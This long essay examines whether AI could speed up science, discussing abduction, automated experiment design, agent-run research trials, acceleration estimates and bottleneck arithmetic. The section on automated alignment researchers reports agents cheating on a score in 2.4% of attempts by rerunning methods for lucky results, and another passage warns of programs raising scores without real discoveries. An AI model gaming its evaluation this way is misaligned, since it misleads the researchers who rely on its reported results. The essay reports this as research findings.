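In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models will not produce a theory like general relativity, however much computing power they have. He borrows a distinction between deduction, induction and abduction from Peirce, the philosopher who used playing cards to randomise an experiment. Deduction applies a known rule to a case. A doctor who knows that a drug causes drowsiness deduces that her patient will be sleepy. Induction works out the rule from many cases, such as a hundred sleepy patients. Abduction invents an explanation for a surprising fact. A doctor who finds a patient asleep when he should be alert might guess that somebody mixed up the bottles.

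Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and rapidly getting better at deduction. He finds it plausible that a modern model, given Einstein's physical assumptions, could derive general relativity and correct the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. But he thinks it could not have come up with those assumptions. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors needs errors to reduce, and Newton's theory made hardly any. Physicists explained the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, by supposing an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. Einstein got further by imagining what a person falling off a roof would feel. Zahavy concludes that machines need realistic simulated worlds in which they can act, for example by cutting a lift's cable to find out what happens inside.

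The argument about errors is sound but incomplete, because Einstein had another signal. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly over any distance, which conflicts with special relativity. Zahavy himself thinks a machine could find contradictions like this by searching the literature. It is still unclear whether it could also devise the right repair.

ARIA's results count against any broad claim that language models can only recombine rules they have read. The chemistry world's five rules were not in any textbook, and GPT-5.5 found all of them. Zahavy could reply that Albert had instruments and could gather plenty of observations, so finding the rules was only induction.

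Zahavy would find it harder to answer the results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that he himself offers as a test of abduction. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Zahavy says that these are too few examples for induction, so the solver has to leap to the most plausible explanation. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzles, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original version.

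That leaves the narrower claim that a language model cannot imagine the revealing situation in the first place. Neither Hla's model nor Albert refutes it, because Hla supplied the situations, and Rowstron and Chadha told Albert to look for hidden rules. Zahavy may be right, but "structurally incapable" is a much stronger conclusion than his evidence supports. He analyses one discovery, by a man who reported that words played little part in his thinking, and many scientists have made discoveries in other ways.

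### Experiments that people had not thought of

The best evidence that machines can find ideas people missed comes from the design of physics experiments. Mario Krenn, who leads a research group at the University of Tübingen, has spent about ten years writing programs that search for useful arrangements of optical equipment. Krenn and Champion (2026) report in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that these programs have found experiments no human physicist could find, and that laboratories have since carried out many of them. In 2017 one design revealed a new way to entangle photons, which means linking particles of light so that measurements on them are correlated more strongly than classical physics allows. Krenn's group usually needs weeks to understand why such a design works.

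A more striking example is the design of gravitational-wave detectors, which measure tiny distortions of space. Hundreds of researchers have worked on it over the last 20 to 30 years. Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used a computer to search for alternatives and found more than a dozen new designs that should, in theory, be more sensitive. The physicists can confirm this by calculation, but after studying the designs for half a year, they still did not understand the overall idea behind them.

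This is close to the kind of evidence that would count against the near-optimality claim, since many experts had looked for better designs for decades. The comparison is also fairer than most, because anyone can calculate how sensitive a design should be without relying on the program that found it. However, the evidence comes from Krenn's own account of his work, and a design that does well in a calculation may be too expensive or delicate to build.

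Designing a detector is also more like chess than like medical research. The laws of optics are known, the goal is a number, and a computer can evaluate a design without building it. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect machines to do well at this. They could also say that physicists now have this method, since people chose the goal and wrote the program. That reply is reasonable, but it implies that the methods of 20 years ago were some way from the best for this kind of problem, even when very able people used them.

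The detectors don't contradict Deutsch's view that people can understand any explanation. The program found arrangements with high scores but produced no explanation for them, and nobody has explained them yet.

Krenn's earlier work suggests that better tools can help people understand the designs that machines produce. His group adopted the philosopher Henk de Regt's definition of understanding, by which scientists understand a phenomenon when they can see what a theory about it implies without doing the exact calculation. In 2021 the group introduced Theseus, a program that represents an experiment as a network of dots and lines and removes every unnecessary part. Physicists could usually understand the simplified designs at once. In one case they saw how to extend a design for simple quantum states to more complicated ones.

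Krenn and Champion also suggest searching for better methods directly. Researchers would write rules of inquiry as programs, including rules for generating hypotheses and choosing experiments, test them in simulated worlds, and keep those that led to the best discoveries. Dubova and colleagues did this on a small scale when they compared seven ways of choosing experiments. It is hard to decide what counts as a good discovery, and a different way of scoring might have favored a different method in Dubova and colleagues' model. Krenn and Champion warn that programs could also learn to raise their scores without making better discoveries.

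### Research without a score

Much research has no agreed score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether agents could do such research. They took the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model's incoming data no longer resembles its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of access to the model and further computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

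They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the team's collaborators, as nine of the 11 who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The agents failed mainly at deciding what to do. Their first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the original researchers' early ideas. But the agents tested them on small artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up as soon as the results were disappointing. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other dropped each of its six ideas within 14 hours, then argued that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist.

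Bayes' rule shows why this was a mistake. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and a small experiment has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive. If the experiment finds nothing, the chance that the hypothesis is true drops only to about 42%. With the same false positive rate but a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, it would drop to about 10%. The agents treated negative results from weak experiments as though they came from sensitive ones.

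Criticism did not help much either. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents then added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither looked for a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

To check whether the surrounding software was to blame, the team repeated one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software. The model spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, leaving little for testing its best candidate properly. It found a realistic dataset, which was an improvement, but made no new contribution.

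Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the work and had already answered the questions in their own way. Several members of the core team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study. They published their records so others could check. It would also help to know how an outside researcher would have done in the same six days, since the original authors had taken months. Still, the scores were far below the borderline, and the experts mainly complained about poor choices that more time would probably not have fixed.

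### Research with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on problems that do have scores. They studied ten alignment failures, which are ways an AI system behaves contrary to its developers' intentions, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing ways to retrain a small language model and testing each proposal for about half an hour.

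They compared the results with ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The scoring made this handicap especially serious. A method's score depended on how much of the gap to perfect behaviour it closed on each of several tests, but it was zero if the method failed to improve even one of them. An idea that closed half the gap on three tests and made the fourth slightly worse would therefore get zero. An agent could see which test had gone wrong and try again within the hour. For three of the seven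 failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and luck typically moved each score up or down by two points, the best would still look about five points better than it was. There were only about four human ideas per failure, so they had far fewer chances to benefit from luck. Luck does not explain everything, since the top methods also improved the models' behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. But that test compared the methods with the untrained model, not with the human ideas.

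Even if the agents did beat the researchers, they did research in a familiar way. On the problem of agreeing with users' false beliefs, 98% of their methods used variations of one technique already prominent in the literature. Giving them a human idea to start from made no difference to the results. When Chen and colleagues made two runs accept only novel methods, further audits found that the winning method was much better for one failure and worse for the other. The agents' advantage came from trying many variations quickly and cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with the researchers' $150.

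The rules that Chen and colleagues imposed may be the most interesting improvement in method. Before testing an idea, an agent had to write a short paper describing it, and could not change the paper after seeing the result. A separate program checked that the code matched the description, and another scored the result. This is very similar to preregistration with independent assessment. Agents still cheated in 2.4% of attempts, two thirds of the time by running the same method again to get a better score by chance. Individual scientists had little to gain from adopting preregistration first, but whoever runs a group of agents can require it, so machines might make some research more reliable without reasoning any better than people do.

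### Forecasting and persuasion

To make their view of human limits testable, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Neither task is scientific research, but the results would show how close people already are to the limit of performance on both.

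Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues compared the persuasiveness of AI and people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. In written conversations, the canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them 5.9 points more. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p. In earlier experiments, AI had also outperformed elite competitive debaters.

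This meets part of the prediction's terms. The canvassers were trained people, and a threefold difference in donations is meaningful. But someone who gives 21p of an unexpected bonus to charity is not clearly acting against her own interests, since she may be glad she gave it. Persuading her to hand over her savings would be a much better test. The canvassers also worked alone and in writing, while their experience presumably came mostly from speaking to people. So the result weakens the reasoning behind the prediction, though it does not refute the prediction as worded. If experienced persuaders were near the limit of how persuasive anyone can be, a machine should not have been able to triple their effect on donations, even small ones.

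The evidence on forecasting is less clear. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs regular tournaments in which people and AI systems answer the same questions. In its summer 2025 Cup, the best AI entrant, from the British company Mantic, came eighth. An AI system has reportedly won a Cup in 2026. That would be a notable improvement in a year, but the Cups also cover subjects such as business and technology, and most entrants are individuals. Beating every individual is easier than beating a good team, because averaging several people's forecasts cancels some of their errors.

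A single win can also be luck. Forecasters are often scored by the square of the difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose an AI system's average score is 0.01 better than a team's, and the difference between them typically varies by about 0.1 from one question to the next. A lead of that size would need nearly 400 questions to stand out from chance at the usual 5% threshold. The summer 2025 Cup had about 60, so a lead would have had to be about 0.025 to stand out. Testing the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it would require giving a team of trained forecasters simple automated tools and comparing it with an AI system on several hundred questions about geopolitics.

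## Estimates of how much faster science could go

Even machines that only follow existing methods could follow them much faster than people do. Two well-known estimates suggest that advanced AI could produce about a century of progress in a decade. Most of their critics accept that thinking will get faster but doubt that science as a whole would speed up as much.

### Amodei's compressed century

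Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that advanced AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". The system he imagines is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, runs as millions of copies, and can carry out experiments by controlling robots or instructing people. Amodei has an interest in the prediction because his company sells AI, but he explains his reasoning in enough detail for others to check.

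Amodei compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, which gains little from hiring more of them if it has run out of planes. He lists five things that could limit the value of intelligence in the same way:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace
- missing data, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them
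- complexity, because nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead
- people, including their laws, habits and governments
- the laws of physics

He expects intelligence to eventually provide ways around some of these limits, such as a new test on cells that replaces a slow test on animals.

Amodei's tenfold figure comes from a guess about a small number of discoveries. He thinks biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that these drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most are ways of measuring or altering living things, such as gene sequencing, better microscopes and CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could happen at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have been made years earlier, and many came from small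 projects that few people had thought promising.

These reasons are suggestive but not strong. Someone who makes one major discovery gets more money and better students, which help them make another. And as with the cheap tools that Krauss studied, nobody has counted the small projects that failed.

Amodei is open to a thousand years of progress in a decade, but very sceptical of a century of progress in one year. Researchers can run many experiments at the same time, but an experiment that depends on the result of another has to wait for it. Amodei thinks every major advance needs some minimum number of experiments run one after another.

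He also argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The statistics support him, because small benefits take more patients to detect. If a drug reduces the share of patients who die from 50% to 45%, a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If the drug reduces it to 25%, about 55 in each group are enough. A smaller trial is quicker to fill, but doctors still have to wait ten years to learn whether a drug prevents deaths over ten years.

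### Six hundred times as much research

The philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a more general case in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the research effort AI could supply grows about 25-fold a year, because AI companies each year run models of a given quality about 10 times as efficiently and on about 2.5 times as much hardware. Once AI contributes as much research effort as people do, the total would start to grow at roughly the AI rate.

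They calculate that achieving a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold in that time. A rough calculation shows why. If effort keeps growing by 4% a year, people will do about 1,240 times as much research over the next century as they do this year. To fit that into ten years, effort would have to average 124 times its present level. Because it starts at the present level, it would have to end several hundred times higher.

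MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow for two kinds of diminishing returns. Discoveries get harder as a field advances, and researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. Even so, their conservative scenario far exceeds the requirement. In that scenario, AI effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, and they calculate that this would produce more than three hundred years of progress.

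This calculation treats thinking as the only ingredient of research. The paper acknowledges the problem and allows for experiments and equipment by raising the required growth tenfold, from about 1,000 times to 10,000. But if experiments are a bottleneck, no such increase in thinking can make up for a shortage of them.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a project takes ten years, of which researchers spend five thinking and five running experiments. If they could think 1,000 times as fast, the thinking would take less than two days and the experiments would still take five years. The whole project would go about twice as fast. Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law:

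*speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)*

Here *f* is the share of the time spent thinking, and *s* is how many times faster the thinking becomes. When *f* is one half, thinking 10 times as fast gives an overall speed-up of 1.8, and thinking 1,000 times as fast gives 2.0. Thinking 10,000 times as fast gives almost no further gain.

The result changes if better thinking also helps researchers spend less time on experiments, by choosing more informative ones or avoiding those bound to fail.

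| Share of time spent thinking | Experiments take as long as now | Experiment time cut fivefold | Experiment time cut tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 5.6 | 11 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 10 | 20 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 48 | 92 |

*How many times faster a project becomes when thinking is 1,000 times as fast.*

If researchers spend half their time thinking and the other half on experiments, Amodei's tenfold acceleration requires cutting the experimental time to a fifth, even if thinking takes no time. The two sides therefore disagree more about how many experiments a better researcher could skip than about how fast a machine could think.

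The formula assumes that steps happen one after another, but researchers read and plan while their cells grow, so faster thinking saves less time than the table suggests. However, the formula covers only one project, and a laboratory with unlimited help could run many more at once. Each would still take five years, but more would finish every year if someone paid for the equipment. Researchers also spend time on paperwork, which is neither thinking nor experiment. In a 2018 survey, American academics with federal grants estimated that administrative requirements took up 44% of their research time. AI could fill in many of the forms but could not shorten the wait for committee meetings.

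### How many experiments could a better inquirer skip?

Kelly's 2008 essay on The Technium argued that thought cannot replace experiments. He predicted that "not much" would happen the day after people recognised a smarter-than-human AI. He was attacking a scenario in which the AI works out within hours how proteins fold, emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later has the parts for a microscopic machine that builds other machines.

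The first step of that scenario has partly come true. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which would have taken an enormous amount of work to measure in laboratories. But AlphaFold was trained on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and its predictions have not led to microscopic factories.

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman quotes Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, describing it as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". If the world has about 10 million scientists, that is a century of work by all of them. Biology did not advance by a century that year, because nobody would have spent years on most of the proteins whose shapes AlphaFold predicted, and knowing a protein's shape is only an early step towards a drug.

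*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, says researchers could run experiments faster, make them smaller, run more at once, and choose better ones. It describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. It also suggests a more intelligent researcher might learn from ten experiments what others would learn from a thousand.

The robot exists and is useful, but running experiments in parallel doesn't save time when each experiment depends on the result of the last. If each test takes a week, 1,536 tests run at once take one week, while ten tests run in sequence take ten weeks. The claim that ten experiments could replace a thousand is a conjecture. The example of searching a million hypotheses by ruling out half with each test shows that such a saving is possible in principle, but laboratories rarely meet the conditions it requires.

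*Think Twice* also cites the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and computers arrived within six years, and guesses that innovation ran three or four times as fast as before. Engineers had begun work on radar and jet engines before the war, but the example still shows that people can develop technology much faster when they have enough money and a pressing reason.

Drug development gives a better idea of how much work could be skipped. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Someone who could identify the failures in advance would need only about a tenth as many trials to get the same number of successful drugs, though the trials of those drugs would take as long as before.

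Researchers have already achieved part of this saving. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a drug is 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics supports the idea behind it, for example because people born with a weaker version of the gene it targets rarely get the disease. Choosing experiments better can therefore make a large difference. But researchers could do this only because others had collected genetic data from huge numbers of people, so the improvement depended on new observations as well as better thinking.

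MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that if experiments are the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing the best ones and analysing the results. They add that AI could reuse old data, and that people would have strong reasons to build more equipment. These are good replies to the claim that experiments permanently fix the speed of science, but they do not show that the saving would be fivefold or tenfold rather than, say, twofold.

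Their other reply is that overall progress depends on the average speed across fields, not on the slowest field. Suppose a fifth of all fields went 100 times as fast and the rest did not speed up. The average would be almost 21 times as fast, which is far more than a century of progress in a decade. But a cancer patient might notice no difference, and it is debatable whether five centuries of progress in mathematics would make up for a lack of new medicines.

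### What different fields wait for

Since an average can hide so much, it is more useful to compare fields by what their researchers have to wait for.

| What researchers wait for | Example | Typical wait | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof | Number theory | None, apart from thinking and checking | Faster thinking, automatic checking |
| A simulation | Models of molecules | Minutes to months | More computers, better approximations |
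| Laboratory work | Growing cells, testing mice | Days to months | Robots, smaller samples, fewer failed attempts |
| Human trials | A new heart drug | Years | Drugs with larger effects, better choice of drugs |
| Slow events | Whether childhood diet affects dementia | Decades | Old records, early signs of the outcome |

Mathematics has almost no experimental bottleneck, so it should speed up most. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the same of computer science and simulation-based biology. They expect much less acceleration in particle physics and drug development.

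Engineers trust a simulated bridge because they know the laws that govern it and have compared thousands of calculations with real bridges. Nobody knows all the rules that govern a cell, so biologists can check a simulated cell only by growing real ones. With more of these checks, they can trust the simulation to answer more questions. The speedup from simulations would therefore grow gradually, and the first years might be disappointing.

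In *Automating the Practice of Science*, Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) describe data collection as a major bottleneck. They count tools that automate it, such as weather stations, continuous glucose monitors and online experiments, among the most valuable inventions for speeding science up. But they note that tasks such as recording from inside a living brain can be harder to automate than purely intellectual ones, because they need advanced robots. They add that some goals are hard to state precisely enough for a machine to pursue. For example, choosing between two scientific models can come down to personal taste.

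The main hope for speeding up research on slow events is to find early signs that predict the outcome. Amodei thinks reliable signs of ageing may be what researchers need most to extend life, because they could then test a treatment in months instead of waiting for people to grow old. Such shortcuts can fail badly, as they did when drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats turned out to raise the death rate. A better investigator might have suspected the problem sooner, but would still have needed a trial that counted deaths to be sure.

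### Wolf's good students

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, doubts that AI systems that think faster would also be inventive. In *The Einstein AI model*, he recalls that he was always a top student but found as a doctoral researcher that he could hardly come up with anything that was not already in a book. He thinks AI companies are building systems with the same weakness, and he expects "a country of yes-men on servers" rather than the country of geniuses in a data centre that Amodei expects.

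The two men agree that a few discoveries account for most progress. Wolf thinks these require someone to ask whether everybody is wrong, as Copernicus did about the Earth. Developers train AI systems on what people already believe and test them with questions that have known answers, so he sees no reason for this ability to appear. He says his prediction holds only if present trends continue, and suggests testing a model on a discovery too recent for it to have read about, like the later Einstein test.

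Amodei and Wolf both use CRISPR as evidence. Amodei says scientists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but it took 25 years for anyone to realise that it could edit genes. He concludes that people who were better at making connections would have seen it sooner. Wolf tells the same story to show that someone had to look at a familiar fact in a new way.

Researchers noticed strange repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987, but they did not know what they were for. In 2005 several groups reported that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and an experiment in 2007 confirmed that they help bacteria resist infection. About five years later, in 2012, Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier showed how to turn the system into a programmable cutting tool. Much of the earlier delay came from a lack of data, because nobody could recognise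 the viral DNA until others had sequenced enough viruses. A cleverer reader of the literature could have saved some of the 25 years between 1987 and 2012, but probably not most of them.

Wolf's argument is weaker for tools than for theories. Much of Amodei's list consists of tools, and engineers made gene sequencing thousands of times cheaper through a long series of improvements that mostly didn't require anyone to reject established theory. AI that works like an excellent student could do a lot of that work. If this gave biologists better instruments, some of them might make the discoveries that Wolf thinks AI would miss.

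Later results in mathematics don't settle whether Wolf is right. He expected AI to produce more elegant proofs than the best mathematicians have, but said these would still be a good student's answers to other people's questions. The AI model that disproved the Jacobian conjecture did more than fill gaps between known facts, but a mathematician had posed the problem. The agents that failed at open-ended AI research are better evidence for Wolf, because they did the engineering well but made poor choices about what to pursue.

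### More papers and better epicycles

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* that AI might make science slower. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but progress, as far as anyone can measure it, has stayed constant or slowed. They compare using AI to produce more papers with adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at the toll booth.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons is that readers have limited attention. A scientist who can read 200 papers a year covers a tenth of a field that publishes 2,000. If AI helps the field publish 10,000, she covers 2%, and she will probably choose papers by people she has heard of. James Evans found this crowding in citation records. They also fear that errors will spread, because AI tools are easier to use than to understand. Before chatbots became common, mistakes in machine learning had already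 affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. A review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID with AI found that none had produced a tool doctors could use.

Their most original worry is that better predictions will keep bad theories in use. Ancient astronomers thought the planets circled the Earth, and they corrected errors in their predictions by adding epicycles, small circles on top of the large ones. The predictions became very good even though the theory was still wrong. AI systems can fit data far more flexibly than epicycles can. Vafa and colleagues trained a model on 10 million planetary orbits, and it predicted orbits very well without learning the law of gravity that produces them.

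Astronomy also offers an example of concern for prediction leading to a better theory. Johannes Kepler cared so much about prediction that he gave up circular orbits when his best one missed Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. The danger comes from a model flexible enough to absorb any error, which leaves scientists no reason to look for a new theory. They could guard against this by also testing models under conditions very different from those they were trained on, where a model that has only memorised the pattern is likely to fail.

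Narayanan and Kapoor add that solving problems can damage a field if people don't understand the solutions. The mathematician William Thurston proved so many important theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, that others left the subject. Few could follow his proofs, and there seemed to be little credit left to win. Thurston thought the field and related ones would have advanced faster if people had stayed.

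A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, objected that it describes the AI of July 2025, whereas people who predict a century of progress mean very different future systems. This is a fair criticism of using the essay against Amodei, because his imagined system would read every paper and could check the statistics in each, so human attention would matter less. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI could help to find errors and explain difficult proofs if journals and funders rewarded such work. Their argument is stronger as a warning about the next few years, when people will still decide which results to believe and whom to promote.

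### What happened when writing code became faster

Programming is the best place to observe a bottleneck, because AI has already made one step of the work much faster and companies record nearly everything their programmers do.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who started using AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with agents that work alongside a programmer and 180% with agents that work alone. But according to MIT Sloan, the developers produced only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

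Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human steps between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so one is a poor replacement for the other. In the formula economists usually use with this measure, if both kinds of effort matter equally at the start, unlimited AI effort with the same human effort would raise output by only about 26%. Equal weighting is a simplification, but the result is close to the observed 30%. App stores also gained a moderate number of new apps, but total app use did not rise.

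One of those human steps is code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, describes a company that told its developers to double their output with AI, which they had nearly done after ten months. Each reviewer then handled about twice as many changes, and automated review soon covered more of the code than people did. When people did review a change, they increasingly approved it without comment.

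Surprisingly, developers did not have to undo or repair a larger share of the changes. Much of the human reviewing may have been unnecessary, or the harm may take longer to appear. Developers also chose when and how much to use AI, so the study can't show exactly how much of the gain the tools caused. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports the same pile-up of unreviewed changes at other organisations. It also cites a study in which AI moved developers' effort from writing code to reviewing it, without making them more productive. One company, StrongDM, has responded by forbidding people to review its code.

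AI companies should see the largest effects, since they have the newest models and do most of their research on computers. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its own pace that it could attribute to AI. This does not rule out smaller gains.

Much of the case for extreme acceleration depends on a loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that the outcome depends on the product of the strengths of the links in the loop. Suppose that improving AI by 10% raises research output by 5%, and that raising research output by 10% improves AI by 12%. The strengths are 0.5 and 1.2, and their product is 0.6. Each round then produces 60% of the improvement of the one before, so the gains shrink toward zero and add up to about two and a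 half times the first. If the product were above 1, each round would produce a larger improvement than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues concluded from a rough calculation that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger. MacAskill and Moorhouse had estimated a roughly even chance of a self-sustaining loop in software once AI can do the research. The two findings are compatible because the first describes 2026 and the second describes a later stage. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might improve more on the tests used in AI research than at other work, in which case a strong loop in AI research would help biology or medicine less.

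Software is an imperfect proxy for science. Programmers can run a test in seconds and undo a mistake in minutes, which biologists usually can't, so biologists would probably gain less from the same tools. But apps have to compete for customers' limited time, unlike a useful discovery about malaria. These studies also measured tools that still left many decisions to people. The system Amodei imagines would review the work and choose the projects too, which would remove most of the bottlenecks that Demirer and He found in programming, but biologists would still have to wait for cells to grow.
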